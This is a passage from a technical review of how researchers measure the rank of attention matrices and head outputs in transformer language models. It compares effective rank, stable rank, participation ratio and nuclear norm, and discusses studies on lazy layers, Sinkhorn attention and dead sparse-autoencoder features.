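|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

Lee concludes that the low rank comes from the text, not from the weights. The flat weight spectrum shows that the query-key weights alone do not force the scores into a few directions, but it is less clear how much the low rank reveals about language. In one LLaMA-3.2-1B head mapped in a companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), the first token's score averages about 6.1 above its row's mean, while a token's score for itself averages only 1.5 above. A column that is high in every row counts as a single strong direction, so attention sinks may explain part of the low rank. Lee's matrices also include scores for later tokens, which the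 causal mask would hide.

Attention weights can have a much higher rank than the scores they are computed from. With 256 tokens and a head dimension of 64, the raw scores have rank 64 at most, but the attention weights have rank 256 after softmax and the mask. Lee also rebuilt the attention weights from the ten strongest components of the scores. In the median case, this put about 16% to 23% of a token's attention on the wrong tokens, even though those components hold at least 90% of the scores' sum of squares in a typical head.

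### Sinkhorn attention and a change of verdict

Softmax normalises only the rows of A, so the column of a heavily attended token can sum to far more than 1. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales rows and columns in turn until both sum to 1, which spreads attention more evenly. In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) tested whether this delays rank collapse. They trained 24-layer transformers with softmax and with Sinkhorn on one text dataset and two image datasets.

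One study first multiplied attention matrices from randomly chosen heads in successive layers and measured how far each product was from rank one by dividing its second-largest singular value by its largest. It then took the matrix of token vectors that the networks produced and divided the size of the rows' deviations from their average by the size of the whole matrix.

| Dataset | Products in which Sinkhorn kept more rank | Advantage in the network's outputs |
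|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news articles) | 98.6% | Clear |
| Cats and Dogs (photographs) | 78.8% | Little or none |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 65.5% | Little or none |

The percentages are for complete transformers and are averaged over products of one to eight matrices. Sinkhorn appears to help on all three datasets when only the products are measured, but on just one when only the outputs are measured. Lapenna and colleagues consider the attention matrices the most direct way to compare the two methods because the outputs also depend on the input and the value weights. That is reasonable for studying how attention mixes tokens, but the outputs are better evidence of whether the tokens become alike.

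The products also have weaknesses. As the paper describes the sampling, each matrix in a product can come from a different input, so the product need not match anything the network computes. The ratio may also favour Sinkhorn for a reason unrelated to lost differences. Sinkhorn makes rows and columns both sum to 1, which fixes the largest singular value at 1. With softmax, that value can reach √n if all n tokens attend to the same one, and a larger value lowers the ratio even if the second singular value is unchanged. The two measurements also define distance from collapse differently, so the choice of matrix may not explain the whole disagreement.

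As a control, the researchers repeated the product measurement on random matrices, and the difference between the two methods disappeared. Sinkhorn's advantage is therefore not a general property of matrices whose rows and columns sum to 1. The researchers suggest that it depends on correlations between the attention matrices of successive layers.

### A sampling procedure

**Where to record.** A hook is a function that records what enters or leaves part of a network. The most useful place for one is the output projection, where Xu put it. This module is called `attention.dense` in Pythia models and `self_attn.o_proj` in Llama-style models. Its input contains the outputs of all heads side by side, with head h (counting from 0) in columns h·d_h to (h+1)·d_h − 1. Multiplying those columns by the head's slice of the projection gives the projected head output. The module's output is O. Converting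 the recorded values to at least 32-bit precision before computing singular values avoids needless rounding errors.

The effective rank of Z can also depend on the software version. Older versions of TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, moved each head's value bias into the output bias by default. This doesn't affect the model's predictions, but because each row of A sums to 1, it subtracts the same vector from every row of Z, which can change the rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that version 3, released in April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights, and that version 4 removed the old loader.

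A sensible minimum is four times as many rows (one per token) as the head has dimensions, or 256 rows for a 64-dimensional head. At that ratio, a matrix of random numbers scores about 97% of the maximum. Computing one score per text, then reporting the average and spread, tests whether positions receive different information. Lee's counts varied by about one across the five books, but other heads and measures may vary more. Taking the same position from every text tests whether the head responds to content. Stacking all positions from all texts mixes the two questions. Wang and colleagues stacked them this way for whole layers and checked that their sample was large enough to give stable results.

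Subtracting the average row from every row before measuring rank removes whatever the rows share, such as a bias or a contribution from an attention sink. It also hides collapse in which the rows become nearly identical. For the earlier matrix of near-identical rows (1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere), subtraction changes the singular values from 3.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0. This raises the effective rank from near 1 to exactly 2, the same value the identity matrix has after subtraction.

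The average row accounts for 99.8% of the sum of squares for the near-identical rows and 33% for the identity matrix, so this share distinguishes the two cases. The best practice is to report it along with the effective rank before and after subtracting the average row.

Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length. Their rows contain no text and can resemble one another, which distorts the rank. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids the problem. So does giving the model its padding mask and deleting the padded rows (and, for A, the padded columns) before computing singular values.

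The first token needs separate treatment because under a causal mask it can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, Z at that position is identical for all texts and trivially has rank 1. Measurements over tokens are best reported both with and without the first row. Deleting that row does not remove the first token's influence on the other tokens, which may still attend to it. Wang and colleagues also excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Any such exclusion rule should be reported with the results.

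**Pooling.** Some researchers pool each text's token vectors by averaging them, then compute the rank over texts. The result depends heavily on which tokens each text contains. In their paper on networks without attention, Haggi-Mani and Rish used artificial sequences that tended to stay among a few tokens for long stretches. The effective rank fell 6.5-fold from the first layer to the last after pooling, but did not fall when the matrix had one row per position.

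The second figure may not be reliable. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish describe the same kind of network and data but report that the position-level rank fell from 12.7 to 1.8. The argument against pooling still holds, because averaging discards the differences between positions.

A random matrix of the same size gives a baseline for the rank that sample size alone would produce, and an untrained copy of the model gives a baseline for the rank that the architecture produces. In Xu's Pythia models, the energy effective rank (computed from squared singular values) of first-layer heads started at about 60 and fell to between 2 and 30 during training, so a high rank doesn't show that a head has learned anything.

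Running the model on texts with their tokens shuffled shows how much of the rank depends on word order. The shuffling has to happen before the text enters the model, because reordering the rows of a finished matrix leaves its singular values unchanged.

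## Computing effective rank, stable rank and nuclear norm

After choosing a matrix, a researcher still has to summarize its singular values in one or two numbers. The common measures can differ more than a hundredfold on the same matrix. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 shows why they differ. In the table, σ is a singular value, σ₁ is the largest one and r is the algebraic rank. Sums run over all singular values, and logarithms are natural.

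| Measure | Formula | Range | Value for 10, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance rank at 0.0001 | Number of σ larger than 0.0001 · σ₁ | 1 to r | 4 |
| Energy-threshold rank at 90% | Fewest σ whose squares reach 90% of Σσ² | 1 to r | 1 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p log p), with p = σ / Σσ | 1 to r | 2.21 |
| Energy effective rank | exp(−Σ q log q), with q = σ² / Σσ² | 1 to r | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1 to r | 1.06 |
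| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1 to r | 1.03 |
| Nuclear norm | Σσ | 0 upwards | 13 |

Multiplying the matrix by ten raises the nuclear norm to 130 and leaves the other six values unchanged. For a matrix of zeros, the nuclear norm and the two counts are 0, but the other four measures are undefined.

### What each measure misses

The tolerance rank counts a singular value just above the cutoff the same as the largest one. Yamagiwa and colleagues used NumPy's `matrix_rank` function to compute this rank for the head weights of GPT-2 small and found 64, but a few of the singular values counted are close to zero. NumPy's default cutoff depends on the matrix size and the number format. For a 768 × 64 matrix in 32-bit numbers, it is about 0.00009 times the largest singular value.

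The energy-threshold rank depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In the example, the largest singular value accounts for 97.1% of the sum of squares, so the rank is 1 at a threshold of 90%. It rises to 2 at 98%, 3 at 99% and 4 at 99.5%.

Stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the sum of squares, so a value near 1 does not show how many weaker directions there are. The singular values 10, 1.73, 0 and 0 also give 1.03, although that matrix has only two directions instead of four. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) applies stable rank to both weights and token representations and describes it as a smoothed measure of rank, which is accurate in that the value changes gradually.

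The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum, but small singular values have little effect on it because it uses fourth powers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank. If several directions are equally strong, the ratio equals their number, and weakening one of them lowers the ratio gradually, by at most 1.

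Effective rank has the opposite weakness, because it gives small singular values a lot of weight. The three small values in the example make up 3% of the sum of squares but 23% of the plain sum, which raises the effective rank to 2.21 even if they are only noise. Energy effective rank lies between these extremes. It reduces the influence of noise, but also that of weak directions that might matter to later layers.

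### The origin of effective rank

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007), a signal-processing paper, because they needed a version of rank that varies continuously. They wanted to find parameter values that make a matrix lose rank, but standard numerical optimisation can't minimise an integer, and the usual substitute, minimising the smallest singular value, is very sensitive to noise.

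Their definition scales the singular values to sum to 1, treats them as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. For the example, the probabilities are 0.769, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077, the entropy is 0.794, and its exponential is 2.21. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on measures of this kind, interprets the result as the number of perpendicular, equally strong dimensions that would be equivalent to the data.

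Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the algebraic rank. It reaches the upper limit only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Transposing, rotating or rescaling the matrix does not change it. Their example is a 4 × 4 correlation matrix. By their formula, its effective rank falls from 4 to 1.49 as the correlation between neighbouring variables rises from 0 to 0.9, while its algebraic rank remains 4.

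The effective rank counts dimensions by how many coefficients are needed to approximate random vectors accurately. Suppose R random vectors each vary independently along M directions, with the singular values as the variances. Multiplying one component from each vector, in every possible combination, gives M^R coefficients. As R grows, the number needed for an accurate approximation grows only like the effective rank to the power R. For variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.21, so that number grows like 2.21^R instead of 4^R.

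This argument treats the singular values as variances. That is correct for a covariance matrix, but for a matrix of token vectors such as the head output Z, the variance along a singular direction is proportional to the squared singular value. For token vectors, the argument therefore supports the energy effective rank. The effective rank of Z is still a well-defined summary of the spectrum, but this argument does not justify it.

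### One name for several formulas

Papers use "effective rank" for at least four quantities. Wang and colleagues use the original definition, which gives 2.21 for the example. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) uses (Σσ)² / Σσ² for query, key and value weights, which gives 1.64. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, which gives 1.06, and notes that this quantity is also called the participation ratio.

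The fourth version applies the original formula to a covariance matrix. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models give very similar answers, does this with text embeddings. A covariance matrix's singular values are proportional to the squares of the centred data matrix's singular values, so the result is the energy effective rank of the data, which is 1.18 for the example.

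"Participation ratio" can be ambiguous too. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) divides it by the number of tokens, so it cannot exceed 1. With four tokens, the example would score 0.27 instead of 1.06. *MLoRA* (2026) warns that effective rank and the participation ratio are different measures. Comparing values between papers requires checking whether the formula squares the singular values, whether the input was a data matrix or its covariance, and whether the result was divided by a dimension.

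The formulas are closely related, however. Jiachun Li (2026) shows in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* that stable rank, the participation ratio and the energy effective rank all belong to the Rényi family of entropies of the shares q. Stable rank is 1 divided by the largest share, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and the energy effective rank is the exponential of the ordinary entropy. The formula from *The Order Is The Message* belongs to the same family and gives small shares more weight than the other three.

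As a result, the measures always come in the same order:

```
stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ energy effective rank
            ≤ (Σσ)² / Σσ² ≤ effective rank ≤ algebraic rank

example:  1.03 ≤ 1.06 ≤ 1.18 ≤ 1.64 ≤ 2.21 ≤ 4
```

They are all equal when the non-zero singular values are equal. A reported stable rank is a lower bound on the effective rank of the same matrix, but it gives no useful upper bound.

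### What the nuclear norm adds

A scale-free measure such as effective rank cannot distinguish a head with a large output from one with an output near zero. If a head's output has four nonzero singular values, each 0.001, its effective rank is 4, the maximum for four directions, but the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Its nuclear norm, 0.004, reflects how small the output is.

The nuclear norm does not measure size alone, though. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries (or of squared singular values), does. In the example it is 10.15. The nuclear norm is always at least as large as the Frobenius norm and at most √r times as large:

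```
Frobenius norm  ≤  nuclear norm  ≤  √r · Frobenius norm
     10.15      ≤       13       ≤        20.30
```

It equals the lower limit when the matrix has a single direction and the upper limit when all r directions are equally strong. A change in nuclear norm can therefore come from a change in size, in spread or in both. These three matrices all have a nuclear norm of 13:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Squared ratio of nuclear to Frobenius norm | Effective rank |
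|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10.15 | 1.64 | 2.21 |
| 3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 3.25 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |

Dividing the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm removes the effect of the matrix's overall scale, and squaring the ratio gives a value from 1 to r. For the example, this is 13² / 103, or about 1.64. *The Order Is The Message* calls this quantity effective rank.

The raw nuclear norm is best reported with a rank measure. If the nuclear norm doubles while the effective rank stays the same, the head is probably writing the same kind of pattern more strongly. If the effective rank also rises, the Frobenius norm shows how much of the nuclear norm's increase is due to scale.

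Text length also affects the nuclear norm. Repeating every row of Z once multiplies each singular value by √2, although the token vectors have not changed. For texts of similar content, the nuclear norm of a head output therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Dividing by that square root makes the norms of texts of different lengths comparable.

The same correction does not work for the attention matrix A. If every token attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and its nuclear norm is n, the number of tokens. If every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, Li and Yao prove that the nuclear norm grows only like the square of log n.

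### A stable rank of 1.18 and an effective rank of 314

Li and Yao measured the attention matrices of GPT-2 on 12 Wikipedia documents. With 12 layers of 12 heads each, this gave 1,728 matrices at a length of 1,024 tokens. The median stable rank was 1.18 and the median effective rank was 314. This effective rank is the original of the two versions they define and is based on unsquared singular values.

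A typical attention matrix has a stable rank barely above 1 but an effective rank in the hundreds. For example, suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 420 singular values of 0.0207. The small values make up only 15% of the sum of squares, so the stable rank is 1.18. But they make up 90% of the sum of the singular values, and the effective rank is 314.

| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1 | One of 1 and 420 of 0.0207 |
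|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Energy effective rank | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Squared ratio of nuclear to Frobenius norm | 1.64 | 80 |
| Effective rank | 2.21 | 314 |
| Algebraic rank | 4 | 421 |

This spectrum is only illustrative, since GPT-2's real spectra decay more smoothly and the two medians need not come from the same matrix. But it shows that a long tail of weak directions, each about 2% as strong as the first, is enough to produce the gap.

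Stable rank and effective rank can even give opposite answers about which of two matrices is more concentrated. Li and Yao compared each real attention matrix with an idealised one. They placed the singular values of the head's attention scores along the diagonal of a score matrix with zeros elsewhere, then applied the mask and softmax. The idealised matrices had a median stable rank of 27.5 and a median effective rank of 95. Real attention is therefore far more concentrated than the idealised matrices by stable rank, but far less concentrated by effective rank.

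Almost uniform attention can produce a similar gap. Suppose there is no mask, and each of 1,024 tokens has an attention score with itself that is 1 higher than its score with each other token. Softmax then places 0.27% of the token's attention on itself and 0.10% on each other token. The largest singular value of A is 1 and the other 1,023 are all 0.0017, so the stable rank is 1.003 and the effective rank is 154. This head shrinks differences between the value vectors to less than a five-hundredth of their size, but the effective rank barely reflects this. Attention sinks can produce the same gap.

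Stable rank is the better guide to whether a head mostly averages its inputs. Effective rank is better for checking whether the head preserves weak differences that later layers could amplify, provided those differences are larger than the numerical noise. Reporting both is more useful, since a large gap between them suggests a dominant direction with a long tail of smaller singular values.

The gap also tends to widen with text length n. For uniform causal attention, Li and Yao prove that stable rank and energy effective rank grow in proportion to log n, while effective rank grows like a power of n.

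### The calculation

This pseudocode computes all the measures from one list of singular values:

```
function rank_measures(M):
    M = convert M to 64-bit numbers
    s = singular values of M, largest first
    if s[0] == 0: stop                     # a matrix of zeros

    p = s / sum(s)
    q = s^2 / sum(s^2)

    tolerance_rank   = count(s > 0.0001 * s[0])
    energy_rank_90   = 1 + count(cumulative_sum(q) < 0.90)
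    effective_rank   = exp(-sum(p * log(p)))     # use 0 where p = 0
    energy_eff_rank  = exp(-sum(q * log(q)))     # use 0 where q = 0
    participation    = 1 / sum(q^2)
    stable_rank      = 1 / q[0]
    nuclear_norm     = sum(s)
    nuclear_ratio    = sum(s)^2 / sum(s^2)
```

As a test, given the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the function should return 4, 1, 2.21, 1.18, 1.06, 1.03, 13 and 1.64.

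**Tall matrices.** A matrix of head outputs may have millions of rows but only 64 or 128 columns. Its Gram matrix, MᵀM, is then only 64 × 64 or 128 × 128, and its eigenvalues are the squares of M's singular values. The program can add up the Gram matrix batch by batch without ever storing all the rows:

```
G = matrix of zeros
for each batch of rows B:
    B = convert B to 64-bit numbers
    G = G + transpose(B) * B
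s = square roots of the eigenvalues of G, largest first

# set negative ones to 0 first
```

Computing singular values from a Gram matrix loses precision because the matrix's eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Numbers in 32-bit format have about seven significant digits, so a direct calculation can usually resolve a singular value of 0.001 next to one of 10, which is 10,000 times larger. Their squares differ by a factor of 100 million, and the smaller one disappears in the rounding error of a 32-bit Gram matrix. The smallest singular value a Gram matrix can resolve is around 0.0003 of the largest in 32-bit format and 0.00000001 in 64-bit format. A tolerance rank at 0.0001 is therefore unreliable if it comes from a 32-bit Gram matrix.

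The loss mainly affects measures that depend on small singular values, such as tolerance rank, effective rank and nuclear norm. Stable rank and the participation ratio hardly change. The participation ratio can be computed without eigenvalues, as the square of the Gram matrix's trace divided by the sum of its squared entries. Stable rank requires only the largest eigenvalue, which a few steps of power iteration on the Gram matrix can usually approximate.

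**Products of thin matrices.** The attention score matrix is large, but it is the product of two thin matrices, the queries and the keys, so Li and Yao avoid decomposing it directly. They apply a QR decomposition to the queries and keys separately, factoring each into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a small square matrix. The product of the two small matrices has the same non-zero singular values as the full score matrix. The same method works for the projected head output, the product of Z and the head's slice of the output projection.

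Softmax removes this structure, so A needs a full decomposition. Li and Yao computed it in 64-bit precision. Their comparison of 12,096 pairs of attention matrices and their other analyses of the scores took about two hours in total on a laptop.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds values to two to three significant digits. Converting the recorded values to a higher-precision format does not restore the lost digits. The rounding errors behave much like a weak random matrix added to the unrounded matrix, spread over all directions.

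By a rough calculation, rounding a 1,024 × 64 head output of rank 1 to bfloat16 raises the other 63 singular values from zero to around 0.0002 of the largest. A tolerance rank with a cutoff of 0.0001 would count most or all of them, so it could be 64 instead of 1. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of rank 1, the same rounding raises the effective rank to roughly 1.5, while the stable rank remains 1.00. The simplest check is to run the model in 32-bit numbers on a few texts and see whether the results change.

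**Thresholds.** A tolerance should be well above the rounding noise, and 0.01 is safer than 0.0001 for activations recorded in bfloat16. A smoothly declining spectrum has no natural threshold, so a count is more convincing if it changes little when the threshold is set at, for example, 80%, 90% and 95% of the sum of squares. The spectrum with 420 small values fails this test, since its energy-threshold rank is 1 at 80% and 146 at 90%.

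### Averaging ranks and averaging spectra

Most studies measure many texts, heads or training runs and then combine the results. Li and Yao compute the measures for each matrix and then take the median. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) instead start by averaging the singular values of the residual stream. They average the largest values over 300 examples and three training runs, then the second largest, and so on, and compute a single effective rank from the averaged spectrum.

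The two methods can give different results because averaging spectra gives more weight to matrices with larger entries. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has effective rank 2.21, and a matrix with four equal singular values has effective rank 4. The average of the two ranks is 3.1, however the second matrix is scaled. If the second matrix's singular values are all 1, the average spectrum is 5.5, 1, 1 and 1, with effective rank 2.8. If they are all 10, the average spectrum is 10, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.5, with effective rank 3.8.

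Averaging spectra is reasonable when matrices with larger singular values should count for more, and it reduces the noise in each singular value. It also hides variation between matrices, since the result is one number without a spread. Scaling each spectrum to sum to 1 before averaging would remove this weighting.

Neither method accounts for which directions the matrices use. Suppose two texts produce equally strong head outputs, each along a single direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. The average rank is 1, and so is the effective rank of the average spectrum, but stacking the outputs gives a matrix with effective rank 2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* separately reports the average rank within groups, the rank of the differences between groups, and the rank of all the data pooled. The pooled rank is generally not the sum of the other two.

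Some papers average the matrices before decomposing them. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* defines the stable rank of representations using the expected token vector at each position over the dataset. Variation between texts that averages to zero disappears from the averaged matrix, so its rank reflects only what the texts have in common.

A single figure for a layer or a model can also hide large differences between heads. Li and Yao calculated each head's median stable rank and effective rank over the 12 documents, then compared the highest and lowest medians in each GPT-2 layer. In a typical layer, the highest stable rank was 4.2 times the lowest, and the highest effective rank was 6.6 times the lowest.

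## Reading rank across the layers of a trained model

The ranks of a model's attention heads fit in one chart, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its chart has 1,024 cells. Two studies of trained models measured different matrices, so their seemingly contradictory results can both hold for the same model. Sanyal and colleagues found deep layers in which every attention matrix is close to rank 1, while Wang and colleagues found that attention layers write along more than half of the directions available to them.

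### Making a rank chart

Sanyal and colleagues use the 90% energy-threshold rank, or 90% count for short. Their procedure takes a few lines:

```
for each of 100 texts, cut to 100 tokens:
    run the model and keep every attention matrix A
    for each layer and head:
        count[layer, head, text] = energy_rank_90(A)

cell[layer, head]  = average of count over the texts
layer_value[layer] = highest cell in the layer
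```

Fast attention code usually doesn't store A in full, so reading its rank requires running the model with a simpler implementation. In the Hugging Face library, this is the `eager` setting.

The counts are hard to interpret without reference values. For 100 tokens under a causal mask, five simple patterns give these:

| Attention pattern | 90% count |
|---|---|
| Every token reads only from the first token | 1 |
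| Every token puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the token before it | 1 |
| Every token reads equally from itself and all earlier tokens | 5 |
| Every token reads only from the token before it | 89 |
| Every token reads only from itself | 90 |

In the 80/20 pattern, a head whose attention matrix has a count of 1 can still produce a different output at every position. The first token's value vector is often close to zero, and when it is, the head's output at each position is roughly a fifth of the previous token's value vector.

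The statistic used to summarise each layer also affects how layers compare. Suppose the four heads of one layer have counts of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and those of another all have counts of 3. Both layers average 3, but the first has a higher maximum (9 versus 3) and a lower median (1 versus 3). Taking the highest count, as Sanyal and colleagues do, is a cautious way to identify a fully collapsed layer, but if even one head has a high count, it hides the collapsed heads that the full grid would show.

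### Deep layers near rank 1

Sanyal and colleagues call a layer lazy if its highest-scoring head averages 1. Since 1 is the lowest possible count, every head in a lazy layer must score 1 on every text. Three of the last 12 layers were lazy in their 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, compared with 22 of the last 24 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XLarge. Counts in the lazy layers of the 24-layer and 36-layer models stayed near 1 when the threshold varied between 80% and 95%, and texts from a different dataset showed the same pattern.

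The paper concludes that collapse gets worse in larger models, but the models also differed in how much text they trained on. All trained for 100,000 steps, with about 394,000 tokens per step for the 24-layer model and 128,000 for the 48-layer model. The larger model had four times as many parameters but processed about a third as many tokens, 12.8 billion instead of 39.4 billion. Some of its lazy layers may simply be undertrained.

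Models that other organisations trained on far more text show a different pattern. In Llama-3 8B, about 500 of the 1,024 heads were close to rank 1, but they were spread over many layers, and there may be no layer in which all heads collapsed. The share of heads close to rank 1 was also about half in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 58% in OLMo 1B and Cerebras-GPT 2.7B, and 75% in Falcon-7B.

Sanyal and colleagues also counted how many columns of A hold 90% of the sum of squares. In many deep layers the count was one, so the collapsed matrices do not look like uniform averaging, which would give a count of 5. In the lazy layer they plot, nearly all the attention goes to the first token, which makes that token an attention sink.

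### Moving late layers to the bottom of a new network

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether lazy layers had learned anything useful by transplanting them into new models. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small, then trained four new models with four layers each for another 100,000 steps. Three started from a block of the trained layers, and the fourth started from random weights.

| Starting weights | Average of the layers' highest counts | Final validation loss |
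|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.25 |
| Layers 1–4 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| Layers 5–8 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| Layers 9–12 | 1.22 | 3.23 |

The paper concludes that the lazy layers held minimal transferable knowledge, because starting from them gave a loss only 0.02 lower than starting at random. But layers 1–4 had a count seven times as high, and starting from them lowered the loss by only another 0.01. The paper gives a single loss for each starting point, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is more than noise. The clearest result is the advantage of layers 5–8.

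The contrast was clearer with larger models. A 12-layer or 18-layer network initialized with the early layers of GPT-2 Medium or Large learned much faster over 10,000 steps than one initialized with the lazy layers, which again did about as well as a randomly initialized network.

These transplants are not a fair test of how useful a layer is in its own network. Layer 9 was trained on a residual stream that eight layers had already processed, but at the bottom of a new network it receives token embeddings, which it never encountered in training. A layer could do badly there because it had specialised in its old input. Layers 5–8 also moved and did best of all, so a change of position does not always ruin a layer, but layers 9–12 moved twice as far.

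The transplants also moved each layer's MLP, which the rank of A does not measure. In a separate test on a 16-layer model, the final loss was 2.86 with random initialisation, 2.84 with only the attention blocks inherited from a trained model, 2.85 with only the MLPs inherited, and 2.80 with both. Most of the benefit therefore required inheriting both.

Sanyal and colleagues ran another test that kept the layers at their original depth. They initialized layers 16–24 of a new 24-layer model with the weights of the same layers in a trained model, and initialized layers 1–15 randomly. This model ended with a higher loss than one trained entirely from scratch. The copied layers still received input unlike the input they had been trained on, because the layers below them started untrained.

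A theorem in the same paper may also help explain the poor result. If every token gives a share 1 − ε of its attention to one particular token, the gradient that reaches the attention scores is at most 2ε times the gradient at the attention weights. When ε is 0.01, the gradient shrinks by at least 98%. If the copied heads still attended almost entirely to the first token, they would have adapted slowly, whatever they contributed to the original model. A more direct test of a lazy layer's contribution would be to remove its attention from the trained model and measure how much the loss rises.

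### Inheritune

Sanyal and colleagues used their findings to design Inheritune, a method for training shallower models. The new model inherits the embeddings, the prediction head and the first half of the layers of a trained model. It trains for 100,000 steps, then gains two more inherited layers and trains again, repeating until its loss is as low as the original's.

| Model and reduction in layers | Original | Inheritune | Shallow model from scratch | Shallow model from scratch, twice the steps |
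|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 24 to 16 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Large, 36 to 18 | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.97 | 2.84 |
| GPT-2 XLarge, 48 to 24 | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 2.62 |

Inheritune produces shallower models that match the originals, but it needs a fully trained original, and GPT-2 Medium then took three more rounds of training. For GPT-2 XLarge, training the shallow model for twice as long gave a lower loss than Inheritune.

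The results are weaker evidence about whether low rank was the problem. The 16-layer Inheritune model had no lazy layers among its later layers, and the 24-layer one had only 2 among its last 12. But the paper compares these ranks with those of the original deep models, not with those of equally shallow models trained from scratch, so the improvement could come from the reduced depth alone.

### Layer outputs over ten million tokens

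Wang and colleagues report that the attention output O has an effective rank of about 60% of its dimensions, computed over 10 million token vectors after subtracting the average vector. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0), the effective rank of O was 2,506 out of 4,096 dimensions, or 61%. It was 57% in layer 7 and 65% in layer 23, so it rises with depth across these three layers. The effective rank of the residual stream was 88% to 89% in all three.

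Their appendix gives the middle layers of several other models. As percentages of each model's dimension, the effective ranks are:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
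| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |

The attention output is narrower than the MLP output in every row. The residual stream is narrower still in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B on code, although the paper's main text suggests that the attention output is the narrowest of the three. The width also depends on the input text. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream of the same layer uses 77% of its dimensions on Chinese text and 49% on code.

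Wang and colleagues then tested how many directions the model needs. They replaced the attention output of the middle Llama layer with zeros, recorded how much the loss rose, and then restored the output's directions, starting with the strongest. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions, about 1,600, reversed more than 99% of the increase in loss. The effective rank of about 2,500 is more than 50% higher, which fits that measure's tendency to give weak directions a lot of weight.

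MLP outputs needed 95.3% of their dimensions to reach the same mark, and the residual stream needed 96.9%. The MLP is a better comparison for O than the residual stream is, because each adds one contribution to the stream. Setting O to zero removes only that layer's contribution, while setting the stream to zero removes the contributions of all earlier layers.

### How the output projection narrows the spectrum

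The attention output is the product of the head outputs, joined side by side, and the output projection. Either could be responsible for its narrow spectrum. Wang and colleagues separate the two with a short derivation. Here Z stands for the joined outputs of all heads, W for the output projection and e for any direction of length 1 in the residual stream:

```
O = ZW,  so  Oe = Z(We)

let v = We  and  u = v / |v|

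variance of O along e  =  |v|²  ×  variance of Z along u
```

The factor |v|² measures how much the projection amplifies or weakens a direction, and the other factor measures how much the head outputs vary along that direction. Wang and colleagues computed both for every singular direction of O. Among the strongest directions, the spectrum of O closely follows that of the head outputs. The steep fall in O's spectrum among the weakest directions comes mainly from the projection.

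They suggest that this happens because heads write into overlapping parts of the residual stream. Suppose, for example, that two heads each output one number per token, and the two numbers vary independently and by the same amount. If the heads write along perpendicular directions, O has an effective rank of 2. If they write along (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14), which are 8° apart, one singular value of O is 14 times the other and the effective rank is 1.28. The heads still produce two independent signals, but the projection makes one combination of them very weak.

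The projection narrows the spectrum because of what these models learned in training. A projection that amplified the directions in which the head outputs vary least would instead give O a higher effective rank than Z.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The narrow spectrum causes a practical problem for interpretability research. Researchers often analyse activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, or features, using only a few at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. But many features are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over 10 million tokens.

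Low rank may explain why some features never become active. Features usually start as random directions in the full space. If the activations barely vary in many dimensions of that space, some features will respond so weakly that others are always activated instead. A feature that never becomes active receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its direction cannot adjust to fit the data.

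The table shows the share of dead features in autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,768 features and 64 active at a time:

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead features |
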